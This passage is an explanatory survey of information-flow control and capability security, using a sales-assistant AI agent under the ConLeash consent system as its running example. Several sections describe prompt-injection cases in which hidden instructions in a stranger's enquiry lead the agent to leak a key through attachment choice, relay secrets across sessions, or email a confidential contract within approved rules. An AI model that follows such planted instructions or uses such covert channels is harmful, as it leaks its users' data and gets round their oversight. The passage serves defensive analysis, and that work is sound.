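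out(*u*, *w*) = out(*u*, purge(*G*, *w*))

for every sequence *w* and every user *u* in *G*′. In other words, what the members of *G*′ see is the same as if *G* had never done anything.

The definition also applies to particular commands. If the commands that create, change and delete a certain file do not interfere with *u*, and the file did not exist at the start, the file must always appear nonexistent to *u*, even after somebody has created it.

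It follows that changing a secret changes nothing *u* can see. Take two sequences, *w*₁ and *w*₂, that differ only in what the members of *G* typed, say one private key or another. Deleting their commands makes the sequences identical, so

out(*u*, *w*₁) = out(*u*, purge(*G*, *w*₁)) = out(*u*, purge(*G*, *w*₂)) = out(*u*, *w*₂).

Noninterference is therefore a statement about pairs of runs, and a single run may not show whether a system has it. Suppose the assistant sends the standard brochure to an enquirer who is not on the credit list. The run looks the same whether the assistant sends the brochure to everyone or only to people who are not on the list. The difference appears only in a second run, in which the enquirer is on the list. A reference monitor observes only the current run, so it can enforce noninterference only by applying rules strict enough to rule out every such difference.

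Rushby shows when access checks are strict enough. He assumes that an action's output, and any new value it gives an object, depend only on objects that the subject may observe, and that the action changes only objects that the subject may alter. Writing *u* ⇝ *v* for "*u* may affect *v*", he then requires the following:

- if *u* ⇝ *v*, then *v* may observe everything that *u* may observe;
- if *u* may alter an object that *v* may observe, then *u* ⇝ *v*.

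A system that meets all these conditions has noninterference. The Bell and LaPadula rules meet them if labels are fixed. Implicit flows need no separate treatment, because the conditions already assume that anything a subject does could depend on everything it is allowed to read.

The employee's original approvals do not meet these conditions. The assistant writes emails that the customer reads, so by the second condition the assistant may affect the customer. The first condition then requires that the customer be allowed to observe everything the assistant may observe, including the private key.

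Rushby's proof also provides a counterpart to Denning's result on sequences. Noninterference follows from three properties of single steps. First, if two states look the same to an observer, they must give that observer the same outputs. Second, the same action must take two such states to states that also look the same to the observer. Third, an action by someone who is not allowed to affect the observer must leave the state looking the same to the observer. The second property concerns two states that might never occur in the same run. An analyst can prove it about a system's design, but a monitor cannot confirm it by checking the labels on the calls a program makes.

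### Does ConLeash enforce noninterference?

Permission for {untainted} data alone cannot cover a call whose taint component is {untainted, tainted}, because the larger set is not contained in the smaller one. Li and colleagues describe this as "enforcing a non-interference property," but the check covers only one call and the label that call already has. Noninterference would also require the system to label a call as tainted whenever a secret had influenced it in any way, including by affecting whether the assistant made the call at all.

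The published rules do not do this. Suppose the employee has approved emailing untainted files from /project/sales/ to customers, and lets the assistant read the credit list, which is tainted. The assistant then attaches one brochure if the enquirer is on the list and another if not. Both brochures are untainted files in the approved folder, so the two calls have the same flow summary and both pass. In a similar example by Li and colleagues, an agent emails a file as an attachment, and the input location is that of the file, not the context. Their rules do not add the context's taint to such a call. The brochure the enquirer receives depends on a secret, so noninterference fails even though ConLeash has applied its order correctly.

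If the folder contains 16 brochures, the choice of attachment can leak four bits, so 64 emails would be enough to leak a 256-bit key. An ordinary assistant is unlikely to do this by accident, but it could do so if it followed a hidden instruction.

It is harder to say what happens when the assistant reads the key and types it into the body of an email. Li and colleagues label data derived from string literals (text written directly in a call) as untainted. Denning and Denning likewise put constants in the lowest class, reasoning that storing an ordinary constant such as "99" in a variable reveals nothing about any other object. If a protected object happens to hold the value 99, the system should restrict the flow from that object, not from the constant.

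That reasoning works for a constant that a programmer wrote before the program ran. In an agent's call, the model produces the text from its context, which may contain the key, so the text is a computed value even though it looks like a constant. By Denning's rule for computed values, the text's label should be the join of the labels of everything in the context.

Whether ConLeash would catch the typed key depends on how it treats the text, which Li and colleagues do not specify. If it treats the text as coming from the context, the email inherits the context's taint. ConLeash can have a language model label a call, and Li and colleagues specify that the inherited label overrides the model's label if the inherited one is stricter. ConLeash would then prompt the employee. But if it treats the text as a string literal with no earlier source, the email is untainted and her rule lets it through.

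The language model that assigns the labels cannot reliably tell whether a call's arguments contain a secret, because its prompt contains only those arguments and the tool's specification. It might recognize a private key in its usual format, but it would be much less likely to if the assistant had written the key backwards or turned it into a list of product codes.

The design is clearer about data that tools move from one resource to another. Taint follows the data, even through compression. ConLeash also marks the output of any call that executes arbitrary code as tainted, because it cannot determine what the code did. Li and colleagues do not prove noninterference, and they say that their guarantees hold relative to the system's abstract description of each call. On that reading, their claim is defensible only in the narrow sense that a rule for untainted data never covers a call that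 ConLeash has labelled as tainted.

A stricter system could treat the taint of the context like the label on Fenton's program counter. Once the assistant had read the credit list, the system would treat every call that could reach an outsider as tainted, whatever the call contained. If it refused all such calls, neither the choice of brochure nor a retyped secret could leak during that session. But the assistant could no longer send anyone a brochure unless the employee made an exception.

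Even then, the assistant could use two sessions the way Denning's example uses two processes. In the first session, it reads the credit list and saves a note in the sales folder only if the enquirer is on it. In the second, it starts with a clean context and looks for the note. If there is a note, it is tainted, and the system blocks any email. If there is no note, nothing has tainted the new context, so the assistant can send the brochure. From that, the enquirer learns that he is not on the list.

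## How may protected information be released?

Noninterference requires that secret inputs change nothing a public observer can see. This rules out much useful work, so some exceptions are unavoidable. A login program has to tell people whether they typed the right password, so its answer depends on the stored password. Even rejecting "tulip" reveals that the password is not "tulip". Similarly, the price list is internal, but the sales assistant needs to use it to tell a customer what a product costs.

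*Declassification* (Sabelfeld and Sands, 2009) gives two more examples: a program that publishes the average salary from a confidential table, and one that releases a seller's information once the buyer has paid. Noninterference rejects all of these programs, so a system that permits any release needs another way to distinguish intended releases from leaks.

### Label creep

Refusing every release also becomes more costly the longer a system runs. Labels combine by joins, so they rise over time until almost everything is restricted, which is known as label creep. Suppose the employee designates the price list as sensitive. She lets the assistant read untainted files and send untainted text from its context to the internet. Suppose also that ConLeash treats whatever the model writes as coming from its context. A morning's work might then look like this:

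| Call | Taint of the context afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Read the brochure | untainted | allowed by a rule |
| Email a summary of it to a customer | untainted | allowed by a rule |
| Read the price list | tainted | employee asked; she agrees |
| Email the opening hours to another customer | tainted | employee asked |
| Save the opening hours in a new file | tainted, and so is the file | employee asked |

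The opening hours are unrelated to the prices, but one sensitive read restricts everything the session sends afterward. If the employee allows the last call, any session that reads the new file also becomes tainted. Under the rules of Li and colleagues, a write adds the data's taint to any taint the destination already has, and only deleting a resource removes its taint.

In *Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model*, Myers and Liskov (2000) reject restricting every write after a process has observed a secret, because this would be too restrictive to be practical. Their compiler instead tracks a separate label for each variable, so a program can read a secret into one variable and still publish the contents of another. A language model's context is harder to divide, because any part of it may influence the next output. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby,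 Gordon and Sands (2026) therefore label a whole conversation with the upper bound of the labels of all messages sent in it.

### Declassification and endorsement

Declassification is the deliberate release of data to readers whom its label would exclude. Quoting one price to a customer declassifies one line of the price list. In the older military systems, only trusted subjects, which were exempt from the star property, could declassify data.

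Endorsement is the counterpart for integrity. It means deliberately treating untrusted data as trusted. Suppose the company wants only trusted data to determine which price it discloses. A customer's enquiry is untrusted, but a short program could find the product number in it, check that the number is in the public catalogue, and endorse only the number. The rest of the enquiry, including any hidden instruction, would remain untrusted.

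A system can separate the two kinds of exception, declassification and endorsement. Garby and colleagues prove that in their language, endorsing data weakens only the integrity guarantee and leaves confidentiality intact. But a theorem of this kind can't establish whether a particular release is wise. Myers and Liskov acknowledge that their model doesn't cover the reasons for declassifying or endorsing something.

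### Labels with owners

A universally trusted subject makes little sense when the parties do not trust each other. *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control* (Myers and Liskov, 1997) therefore proposed labels that record who owns the data. A label is a set of policies, each naming an owner and the readers the owner permits. Owners and readers are principals, which can be users, groups or roles. A principal may read the data only if every policy in the label permits it.

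Suppose the sales department owns the price list and labels it {Sales: Sales, Finance}. The finance department owns a table of discounts, with the label {Finance: Finance, Sales, Auditor}. A quote computed from both must respect both policies, so its label is their join, which in this model is the union of the two sets:

{Sales: Sales, Finance; Finance: Finance, Sales, Auditor}.

Only Sales and Finance appear in both lists of readers. To send the quote to the customer, each owner must relax its own policy:

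| | Readers Sales permits | Readers Finance permits | Who may read the quote |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | Sales, Finance | Finance, Sales, Auditor | Sales, Finance |
| After Sales adds the customer | Sales, Finance, Customer | Finance, Sales, Auditor | Sales, Finance |
| After Finance adds the customer | Sales, Finance, Customer | Finance, Sales, Auditor, Customer | Sales, Finance, Customer |

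A process may relax only the policies of principals for whom it has authority to act. Let *L*_A be the label that contains, for each such principal *p*, a policy {*p*: } with no readers at all. Then the process may declassify data from *L*₁ to *L*₂ if

*L*₁ ⊑ *L*₂ ⊔ *L*_A,

where ⊔ is the join. A policy with no readers is at least as strict as any other policy with the same owner, so *L*_A takes care of every policy the process has authority over. *L*₂ must still enforce all the others. If the assistant acts for Sales alone, it can add the customer to the Sales policy but cannot change the Finance policy.

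Myers and Liskov's main example is a tax program. Bob wants to use it without letting it leak his income, and the firm that supplies it wants to protect a private database of tax-saving methods. Intermediate results carry the label {Bob: Bob; Preparer: Preparer}, so nobody can read them. The program has the firm's authority, so it can remove the firm's policy from the finished form, which Bob may then read. It cannot remove Bob's policy, so it cannot send his data to anyone else.

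The finished form may still reveal something about the database. Myers and Liskov suggest that the firm could charge more for each form than that information is worth. They also recommend giving the firm's authority only to the small part of the program that releases the form, so that a bug elsewhere can do less damage.

Declassification in this model applies to a copy of a particular value. Sales can release a quote without changing the label on the price list or on prices added later.

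### Labels in operating systems and in Haskell

Myers and Liskov built their model into Jif, an extension of Java whose compiler checks most flows before a program runs. Three research systems then applied decentralized labels to whole processes, so they could confine programs written in any language. In Asbestos (2005), a process can create a tag for a new category of secrets and receives the right to remove that tag. A process that receives a tagged message takes on the message's tags, if the process's own limits allow it.

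In HiStar (2006), a thread (a single line of execution within a program) must request any rise in its label, because labels that rise automatically can leak secrets, as in Fenton's example.

Flume brought explicit label changes to Linux. It separates the right to add a tag from the right to remove it. A user can let any program add her tag, and so read her files, while reserving the right to remove it for one small program that she trusts. The network has no tags, so a program that has read her files can send data out only through the trusted program. Krohn and colleagues, in *Information Flow Control for Standard OS Abstractions* (2007), moved the MoinMoin wiki to Flume by changing about 2% of its code. The wiki became 43% slower at reading and 34% slower at writing, mostly because Flume runs outside the operating system's kernel.

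LIO, a Haskell library, gives each computation a current label. When the computation reads a value, its current label becomes the join of the old label and the value's label, and the computation can then write only to places whose labels are at least as high. A second label, the clearance, limits how high the current label can rise. For example, a computation that starts at "public" with the clearance "internal" can read the internal price list, but it cannot write to the public network afterward. If it tries to read a confidential private key, the read fails.

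To limit label creep, the original LIO library lets a program run part of its work separately. The program receives the result in a sealed, labelled form, and its label returns to what it was. The program can pass the sealed result around, and its label rises only if it opens the result. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) reuses LIO for software agents.

### What, who, where and when

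The owner's authority settles who may release data, but not how much. Sabelfeld and Sands classify release policies by four dimensions.

*What* concerns the part of a secret that a program may reveal. Let *s*(*m*) be everything a public observer sees when the secret is *m*, and let *f*(*m*) be the part that the policy releases. The program reveals no more than *f* if, for all possible secrets *m* and *n*,

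*f*(*m*) = *f*(*n*) implies *s*(*m*) = *s*(*n*).

If *f* returns only whether a number is odd or even, the observer must see the same thing for 4 as for 10, but may see something else for 7. If *f* is constant, the condition is noninterference. Small releases can add up. Each wrong guess at a four-digit code rules out just one of 10,000 possibilities, but someone with unlimited guesses will find the code.

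*Who* concerns control over the release. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a policy that lets a shop record at most four digits of a credit card number for each purchase. If the policy doesn't specify who chooses the digits, an attacker can ask for different ones each time and obtain all sixteen digits in four purchases.

*Where* can mean a place in the code or a route between security levels, as in Sandhu's example of releasing secrets only through a program that removes the sensitive parts.

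Rules about *when* information may be released can depend on another event, such as releasing a software key only after payment is confirmed. They can also concern computational effort, such as a requirement that an attacker should need an impractically long time to recover a secret.

A policy that is strict in one dimension may be lax in another, and permission for one release can hide a different one. Sabelfeld and Sands propose non-occlusion, the principle that a declassification must not mask other leaks. They illustrate the danger with a naive policy that accepts any run in which the program declassifies something. Under this policy, a program that properly releases one price could leak the whole list in the same run.

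### Robust declassification

Restricting who can declassify data does not prevent an attacker from influencing those who can. Zdancewic and Myers (2001) addressed this in *Robust Declassification*, and Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic (2006), in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, extended the idea to a simple programming language. A release is robust if an attacker can affect neither what the system releases nor whether it releases anything. Their first example is

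if *x* then *y* := declassify(*z*)

where *z* is secret and *y* is public. If the attacker can change *x*, he can decide whether the release happens. If he can cause the system to copy another secret into *z*, he can decide what it releases. If he can do neither, the release is robust.

Let *c*[*a*] be the program *c* with the attacker's code *a* inserted wherever the attacker has control. Leaving aside runs that never finish, the program is robust if, for any two initial states of memory and any two attacks *a* and *a*′, whenever *c*[*a*] looks the same to the attacker in both states, so does *c*[*a*′]. All attacks then distinguish the same secrets, so an attacker who interferes learns no more than one who only watches.

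Myers and colleagues enforce robustness with two checks before the program runs. The data to be declassified must be trusted, and so must everything that determines whether the program reaches the declassification. They prove that every program that passes both checks is robust.

A robust program can still release information it should keep secret. For example, a program that always publishes a private key, whatever anyone does, is robust. The condition is also too strict for many useful programs, such as a password check, where the person trying to log in chooses the guess and so affects what the check reveals. Myers and colleagues therefore also define qualified robustness, which allows a program to endorse certain untrusted data and use it in deciding what to release. An attacker then has some influence over releases, but only through data the program explicitly endorses.

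### Approving a send as a declassification

When ConLeash prompts the employee to approve an email with tainted content and she agrees, she declassifies that content. The data keeps its mark but reaches someone the mark would otherwise have excluded. If she has read the email and seen that it gives a single price to the customer who asked for it, her release of that one value is well informed.

Choosing to always allow such emails is very different. ConLeash turns her answer into a stored rule, which may be broader than the call she saw. Suppose that while the assistant answers a price enquiry on Monday, she accepts two lasting rules:

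- allow reading tainted files in /project/sales/ into the context;
- allow ⟨context, internet, {tainted}, {write}⟩.

On Thursday a colleague saves a confidential draft contract in the folder, which the employee has marked as sensitive. A stranger's enquiry contains a hidden instruction to send him the newest file. The assistant reads the contract and pastes it into an email, and both calls match her rules. Unless one of her prohibitions covers the email, ConLeash sends it without asking her. She has then released a document that did not exist when she gave her approval. Under Myers and Liskov's model, releasing Monday's quote would have left the contract's label unchanged.

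A ConLeash rule fixes *where* most clearly of Sabelfeld and Sands's dimensions, because it specifies the kinds of place that data may leave and enter. However, the published order puts all public internet addresses in one class, although the dialog that Li and colleagues show also lets a user restrict the recipient. The rule fixes *what* only by sensitivity and source, so it does not distinguish a price from a contract in the context. It does not fix *when*, because it has no expiry date or condition such as "after the customer has signed". As for *who*, only the user can create a rule, but the rule does not record who owns the data or who prompted the request.

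Because of this last omission, the lasting rule is not robust. The stranger's message determined both whether the assistant sent something and what it sent. ConLeash cannot account for this, because its taint label records whether data is sensitive, not whether it is trustworthy. A stranger's enquiry contains nothing sensitive, so it can count as untainted.

A one-off prompt is better, since the employee can still refuse. But if she agrees, the release again depends on the stranger's message, so it is not robust in the strict sense. Her click could count as an endorsement of the request, but its value depends on whether she notices what the email contains and who asked for it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper, warns that users may approve a malicious request because they do not understand the prompt. It also requires that external content be unable to expand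 an agent's permissions by itself. A hidden instruction could still expand them by leading a hurried employee to click "always allow".

To meet even the qualified condition, ConLeash would need a second label recording whether untrusted text had influenced a request. After the assistant read a stranger's enquiry, every call it chose to make would be labelled untrusted, and each release would need an endorsement. A program could endorse a product number after checking it against the catalogue, but it has no comparable check for a language model's decision to attach a file.

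## What do capabilities add to a permission check?

The employee's lasting rule for emails with sensitive content applied to every matching call, including one that a stranger's message had prompted. This is ambient authority, meaning rights that apply to a program's requests without the program specifying which right it is using. A capability both names an object and carries the right to use it, so a program that works through capabilities has to choose which right to use for each request.

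### A pointer with rights attached

The term "capability" goes back to Dennis and Van Horn's *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (1966), which describes computers that run many users' programs at once. Each computation has a list of capabilities, or C-list. A capability contains a pointer to an object, such as a segment of memory, and indicates what the computation may do with it. To use a capability, the program gives its position in the list, say "number 3". Any number it gives can only select a capability already on its own list, so it can't gain access to anything else by guessing.

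Dennis and Van Horn provide five kinds of access to memory segments: execute (X), read (R), and the combinations XR, RW and XRW. Ordered by inclusion, R lies below both XR and RW, and those two lie below XRW. X and R have no common lower bound among the five, so the order is a lattice only if "no access" is added at the bottom.

The sales assistant's C-list corresponds to its row in an access matrix. Most operating systems instead store the columns, giving each file an access control list that names the subjects that may use it and how. Rows and columns contain the same cells, but the two designs differ in how programs name objects and how the cells change, which the matrix omits. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) therefore calls the belief that the designs are equivalent the Equivalence Myth.

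Under access lists, a program names a file by a string, such as a path, and the system separately looks up whether the program's user may open it. An access list must also name its subjects, so in practice it names long-lived ones such as user accounts. Miller and colleagues knew of no access-list system that treated each running program as a separate subject. A C-list belongs to a running program, so two copies of the assistant working for the same employee can have different rights when they answer different customers.

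### The compiler that overwrote the bills

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler was stored in a directory called SYSX and recorded usage statistics in a file there, (SYSX)STAT. To allow this, the staff gave the compiler a licence to write to any file in SYSX. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output.

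The billing records were in (SYSX)BILL. A user who had learned this name gave it to the compiler as the file for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which opened the file because the compiler had a licence for SYSX, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds a problem with each. The compiler cannot reject every file outside the user's directory, because users have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It cannot reject every file in SYSX, because the directory did not have that name when the programmers wrote the code, and someone with legitimate access to SYSX might want output there. Rejecting only (SYSX)BILL would leave other sensitive files exposed. The code was correct when written and became wrong when the staff granted the licence. Meanwhile, the rule for whether a program could open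 a file had grown to fourteen "ands" and "ors".

The compiler was a confused deputy, a program led to use its own rights for a party that lacks them. It had rights from the licence and rights from the user who ran it, but no way to specify which to use. Tymshare added a system call to choose between them. The compiler could then try to open (SYSX)BILL with only the user's rights, and the attempt would fail. But some applications soon needed more than two sources of rights, and other things besides files needed protection.

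In a capability system, the compiler holds a capability for the statistics file, and the user supplies another for the debugging file. The compiler writes each kind of output through the matching capability. A user who has no capability for the billing file cannot supply one by typing the file's name, so the compiler does not have to check anything.

Miller and colleagues point out that removing ambient authority is not quite enough. If a program holds separate capabilities for separate purposes but tries each one until it gains access to a requested resource, an attacker who chooses the resource can still misuse the program's capabilities. In Hardy's solution, the user must supply the capability for any resource they choose.

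Unix has both styles, as *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) shows with two commands that copy a file. The command "cp foo.txt bar.txt" gives the program two strings. Since the user might have typed any file name, the program needs access to all the user's files. In "cat < foo.txt > bar.txt", the user's shell opens both files and gives the program two file descriptors, which work much like capabilities. The program needs no other access to copy the file, although Unix still lets it use the rest of the user's rights.

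Like "cp", an agent's file reader usually takes a path, here from the assistant, and opens it with its own rights. If the path came from an instruction hidden in a customer's enquiry, the file reader is in the same position as the compiler. Within the scope the employee has approved, ConLeash does not distinguish a path she intended from one the hidden instruction supplied.

### Attenuation

A program that holds a capability can often pass on a weaker version, which is known as attenuation. In the order on pairs of places and effects, a program with the capability (/project/sales/, {read, write}) could pass on (/project/sales/, {read}), or read access to the brochure alone. It could not pass on a capability higher than its own or incomparable with it. Each program in a chain therefore passes on a capability at or below the one it received, so by transitivity, the last program's capability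 is at or below the original grant.

Two recent designs for software agents adopt this rule. In *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), a delegated grant can keep or narrow its parent's scope but never widen it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) defines an agent's effective authority as the intersection of the capability sets along the chain of people and programs that delegated to it. Tallam argues that this limit also prevents confused deputies.

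Intersecting the compiler's rights with the user's would have protected Tymshare's billing file, since the user had no right to it. But the user had no right to the statistics file either, so the compiler could not have recorded its statistics. A deputy like Hardy's legitimately needs rights that its caller lacks, so it has to keep its own rights separate from its caller's instead of intersecting them.

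### Revocation through an intermediary

In 1974, Redell described a way to revoke access in capability systems by giving a program a capability for an intermediary instead of the object itself. Some researchers later concluded that capability systems cannot revoke access, because nobody else can remove a capability once a program holds it.

Suppose the employee wants the assistant to use the price list only until Friday. She creates a forwarder that passes requests on to the price list and gives the assistant a capability for the forwarder. She keeps a second capability, which can switch the forwarder off, and uses it on Friday. The assistant still has its capability, but the forwarder no longer passes requests on. If the assistant had passed its access to another program, that program would lose it too, because it could reach the price list only through the forwarder.

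The extra step takes some time. According to Miller and colleagues, the capability operating systems KeyKOS and EROS reduce the delay by storing where each forwarder leads. The Model Context Protocol, by contrast, defines no mechanism for revoking a permission, as Li and colleagues note.

### Objects as capabilities

The forwarder works because a program can stand in for a file. The object-capability model generalizes this by treating programs, and everything they can use, as objects that respond to messages. The only way to affect an object is to send it a message through a reference, so the system must prevent programs from forging references, reading each other's private state, or communicating through shared global variables.

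Miller and Shapiro summarize the result as "only connectivity begets connectivity". An object can get a reference from its creator when it is created, by creating a new object, or in a message. To send a reference, the sender must hold both that reference and one to the recipient. Two groups of objects with no references between them and no common acquaintance can therefore never become connected.

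Morris had argued that an ordinary procedure is already the basis of a very flexible protection mechanism if its users can learn about it only by running it.

With objects, attenuation can mean more than removing "write" from "read and write". A programmer could write a price-lookup object that accepts a product number and returns one price, without changing the underlying access rules. The employee could then give the assistant a reference to that object instead of to the price list itself. ConLeash's order has no point for "one price at a time", because its four components describe only locations, sensitivity and effects. But a stranger could still collect the whole list by asking about one product after another, unless the object also limits the number of questions.

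### Permission and authority

In this arrangement, the assistant has no permission to open the price list, but it can still learn prices. Miller and Shapiro therefore distinguish permission, which covers what a program may do to objects it can access directly, from authority, which covers all the effects it can bring about, including through other programs. If the personnel department has its own assistant that answers questions about salaries, the sales assistant may have authority to read salaries even though its cell for the salary table is empty.

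The references that exist at a given moment set a cautious upper limit on authority. If no path of references connects the sales assistant to the salary table, the assistant cannot reach it. If there is a path, the assistant may be able to reach the table, depending on how the programs along the path behave. For example, a forwarder could give the assistant the price list itself as far as the references show, and only the forwarder's code rules this out.

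Miller and Shapiro use this to criticize a 1984 proposal by Karger and Herbert to give a security officer investigating an incident a list of everyone with access to the compromised object. The list would show only permissions, so it would omit anyone who reached the object through a forwarder. It would become less useful as more people used forwarders to make their grants revocable. An approval log for software agents has the same weakness if it records only direct calls.

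### Choosing a file as a way of granting it

Limiting a program's authority to what its task needs seems difficult when the user's choice of file can't be known in advance. Miller and Shapiro give the example of Solitaire, which needs to draw in its window, receive the player's input, and perhaps save the game to a file the player specifies. On an ordinary operating system, it can also read all the player's email.

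A pattern called the powerbox solves this. The game requests a file from a trusted component, which displays a dialog and a list of files, neither of which the game can see. The player picks a file, and the component gives the game a capability for that file alone. The player would have had to pick a file anyway, so no separate permission prompt is needed. Marc Stiegler used powerboxes in CapDesk, an experimental desktop. Miller credits him in *Robust Composition* as CapDesk's creator and main developer.

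The sales assistant could use a powerbox for attachments. When it needs one, the trusted dialog opens and the employee selects the brochure. A hidden instruction could make the assistant ask for a file at an odd moment, but it could not choose the file. In ConLeash, the assistant chooses the file before the employee sees a prompt, so a careless click releases whatever the assistant chose. With a powerbox, even a careless employee would have to find the contract and select it herself to release it. But she must be present for every attachment, which is the burden that lasting approvals are supposed to remove.

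### Can anyone predict where a right will spread?

Programs that pass rights to each other may eventually give a right to somebody who should not have it. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) defines a situation as safe if a given subject cannot acquire a particular right to an object. Its model consists of an access matrix and a set of commands. Each command checks for certain rights and, if they are present, adds or removes rights or creates or deletes subjects and objects.

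They prove that no algorithm can decide safety for every system of this kind. The proof uses the matrix to imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Subjects stand for the squares of the machine's tape, rights record the symbols written on them, and commands carry out the machine's steps. A particular right appears only if the machine halts, so an algorithm that decided safety would also decide whether any program halts, which is impossible.

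This result is about all possible sets of commands, and a particular set may be much easier to analyse. Harrison and colleagues themselves show that safety is decidable in restricted cases, such as systems in which each command performs a single operation. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found an error in the original proof of how hard that case is, which had treated the removal of rights as if it did not matter. Miller and Shapiro complain that readers often take the general result to mean that safety is never decidable, when it is decidable for at least three protection systems.

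The take-grant model is the best-known tractable case. The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* reports that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented it in the same year and showed that one can decide its security in time proportional to the size of the system. The model is a graph in which arrows carry rights, and it has four rules:

- if *x* has the right "take" over *y*, then *x* can copy any right that *y* has;
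- if *x* has the right "grant" over *y*, then *x* can give *y* any right that *x* has;
- *x* can create a new object and have any rights over it;
- *x* can give up rights.

If every node in the graph is an active program willing to cooperate, *x* can obtain a right exactly when a path of "take" and "grant" arrows connects *x* to a program that has the right, regardless of which way the arrows point.

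To see why, suppose the assistant can read the price list and has "take" over a helper program, which has no rights over the assistant. Rights can pass from the assistant to the helper as well as from the helper to the assistant. First, the helper creates a new object with "take" and "grant" rights over it. The assistant takes the helper's "grant" right over this object and uses it to give the object the right to read the price list. The helper then takes that right from the object.

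An administrator can therefore look for paths before any program runs to find out which rights could spread. The rules describe only how rights move, so they don't cover the possibility that the assistant could tell the helper the prices.

### The confinement problem

In 1973, Lampson asked how a customer can use a service without the service leaking the customer's data. Miller and Shapiro compare the problem to buying a pocket calculator from an untrusted manufacturer. Its answers may be wrong, but if it has no wires coming out of it, it cannot send the customer's figures to the manufacturer. In a capability system, the customer obtains the program's code, verifies that it comes with no references of its own, and starts it with only the references she chooses. KeyKOS provided trusted "factories" for this purpose.

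The method does not work for a service already running somewhere else, such as Miller and Shapiro's example of a calculator on the manufacturer's website, because the customer cannot tell what the service is connected to. The same problem applies to a sales assistant whose language model runs on a supplier's computers, because the supplier receives the assistant's context whatever capabilities the assistant lacks. Miller and Shapiro also leave out covert channels.

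Boebert argued in 1984 that a system relying on capabilities alone could not even enforce Bell and LaPadula's rule against writing down. As Miller and colleagues reconstruct his attack, there are two programs, one low and one high, and a segment of memory at each level:

1. The low program has a capability to write to the low segment. It stores a copy of this capability in the low segment itself.
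2. The high program, which may read down, reads the low segment and obtains the capability.
3. The high program reads a secret from the high segment and uses its new capability to write the secret to the low one.

Miller and colleagues accept that this attack works on the system Boebert described. But the attack depends on capabilities being able to travel wherever data can, and most capability systems separate the two. If the high program may read data from the low segment but not capabilities, the second step fails. They cite Shapiro and Weber's verification of the EROS confinement mechanism (2000), which proved that any capability system with independent controls on data transfer and capability transfer can enforce both confinement and the rule against writing down.

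Frantz (2015), in a message to a cryptography mailing list, quotes Jerry Leichter's complaint that the paper "cheats a bit" by answering objections to capabilities with extensions to the model. Miller and Shapiro had already given an answer that avoids this charge, using only what Dennis and Van Horn's 1966 design provides. They write two small objects that share a variable. The low program receives the object that can only store an integer in the variable, and the high program receives the object that can only read it. Integers can therefore pass from low to high, but nothing can pass from high to low, and capabilities cannot pass in either direction. This shows that plain capabilities can enforce the rule, but it also makes security depend on the code of the two objects being correct.

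Boebert's attack still applies where a capability is just a string of characters, because any channel for text can then carry it. This matters for language models, which read and write text. If a password-like token for the price list appeared in the assistant's context, a hidden instruction could have the assistant email the token to a stranger, who could then use it. Dennis and Van Horn's numbered lists avoid this because the context would contain only "capability 3", which is useless to anybody with a different list.

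Several later systems put these ideas into practice. seL4 is a small operating-system kernel that controls access through capabilities. A machine-checked proof published in 2009 shows that its code matches its specification. Later proofs cover the isolation of programs from each other, but not leaks through timing. Capsicum, now part of the FreeBSD operating system, lets a program enter a mode in which it can no longer open files by their global names and must use the file descriptors it has or receives. CHERI builds capabilities into the processor. Each pointer carries limits on the memory it can reach and what a program may do there, and the hardware lets programs tighten these limits but not relax them. Arm's Morello board, a research prototype from 2022, implements CHERI.

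### Misuse inside an approved scope

Attenuation narrows rights as programs delegate them, whereas ConLeash's consent rules become broader as the user approves more. In Li and colleagues' example, a user chooses to always allow reading main.py and utils.py, and ConLeash can merge the two rules into one that covers the whole folder. Their ideal version of this step finds the smallest set of rules that would have produced all the same decisions so far. Many sets of rules meet that condition but differ on files that haven't been requested yet, and the smallest set tends to be permissive. In practice, ConLeash lets the user choose from a few broader scopes.

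The employee already has the rights she approves for the assistant, so the contrast in direction is smaller than it looks. Widening a rule is similar to handing over another capability, and an assistant that keeps every capability it receives can accumulate a long C-list. The more important difference is which requests a grant applies to. A consent rule covers any matching call, whoever's text prompted it, whereas a capability applies only when its holder selects it, and that holder can be a copy of the assistant that exists for a single enquiry.

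Suppose the employee has given ConLeash two lasting rules. One allows the assistant to read anything in /project/sales/, and the other allows it to email untainted (non-sensitive) files from that folder to outsiders. In the capability design, a small trusted program starts a fresh copy of the assistant for each enquiry. The copy receives three capabilities, which let it read and attach the brochure, look up a single price, and reply to the sender. It has no other way to reach files or the network. Now suppose a stranger's enquiry contains a hidden instruction, and the assistant follows it.

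| Hidden instruction | Two consent rules | Three capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Send me the private key | ConLeash asks the employee | impossible |
| Send me the draft contract in the sales folder, which nobody has marked as sensitive | allowed | impossible |
| Send the brochure to 5,000 strangers | allowed | impossible |
| Tell me a price that I should not know | ConLeash asks if the price list is marked as sensitive | allowed |

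The contract and the mass mailing are misuses within the approved scope, and only the capabilities prevent them. The capabilities do worse in the last row because they don't track whether a price is confidential, so a stranger who poses as a customer gets an answer. Preventing that would require labels, or a lookup object that records which prices are public.

Much of the capability design's advantage comes from its narrow grants. If the employee gave one long-running assistant capabilities for the whole folder and for emailing anyone, the assistant could send both the contract and the mass mailing. ConLeash's dialog also lets her set narrow limits on the attachment and the recipient, so a rule for sending the brochure to one customer would stop both the contract and the mass mailing. But she would have to answer a prompt for each new customer, whereas the trusted program can create the reply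 capability from the sender's address without asking her.

Zhang's system combines the two designs. An action needs both a capability and approval by a policy or a person, and approval cannot make up for a missing capability. If the employee hurriedly clicked "always allow" on an email to strangers, the assistant still could not send it without a capability to email them.

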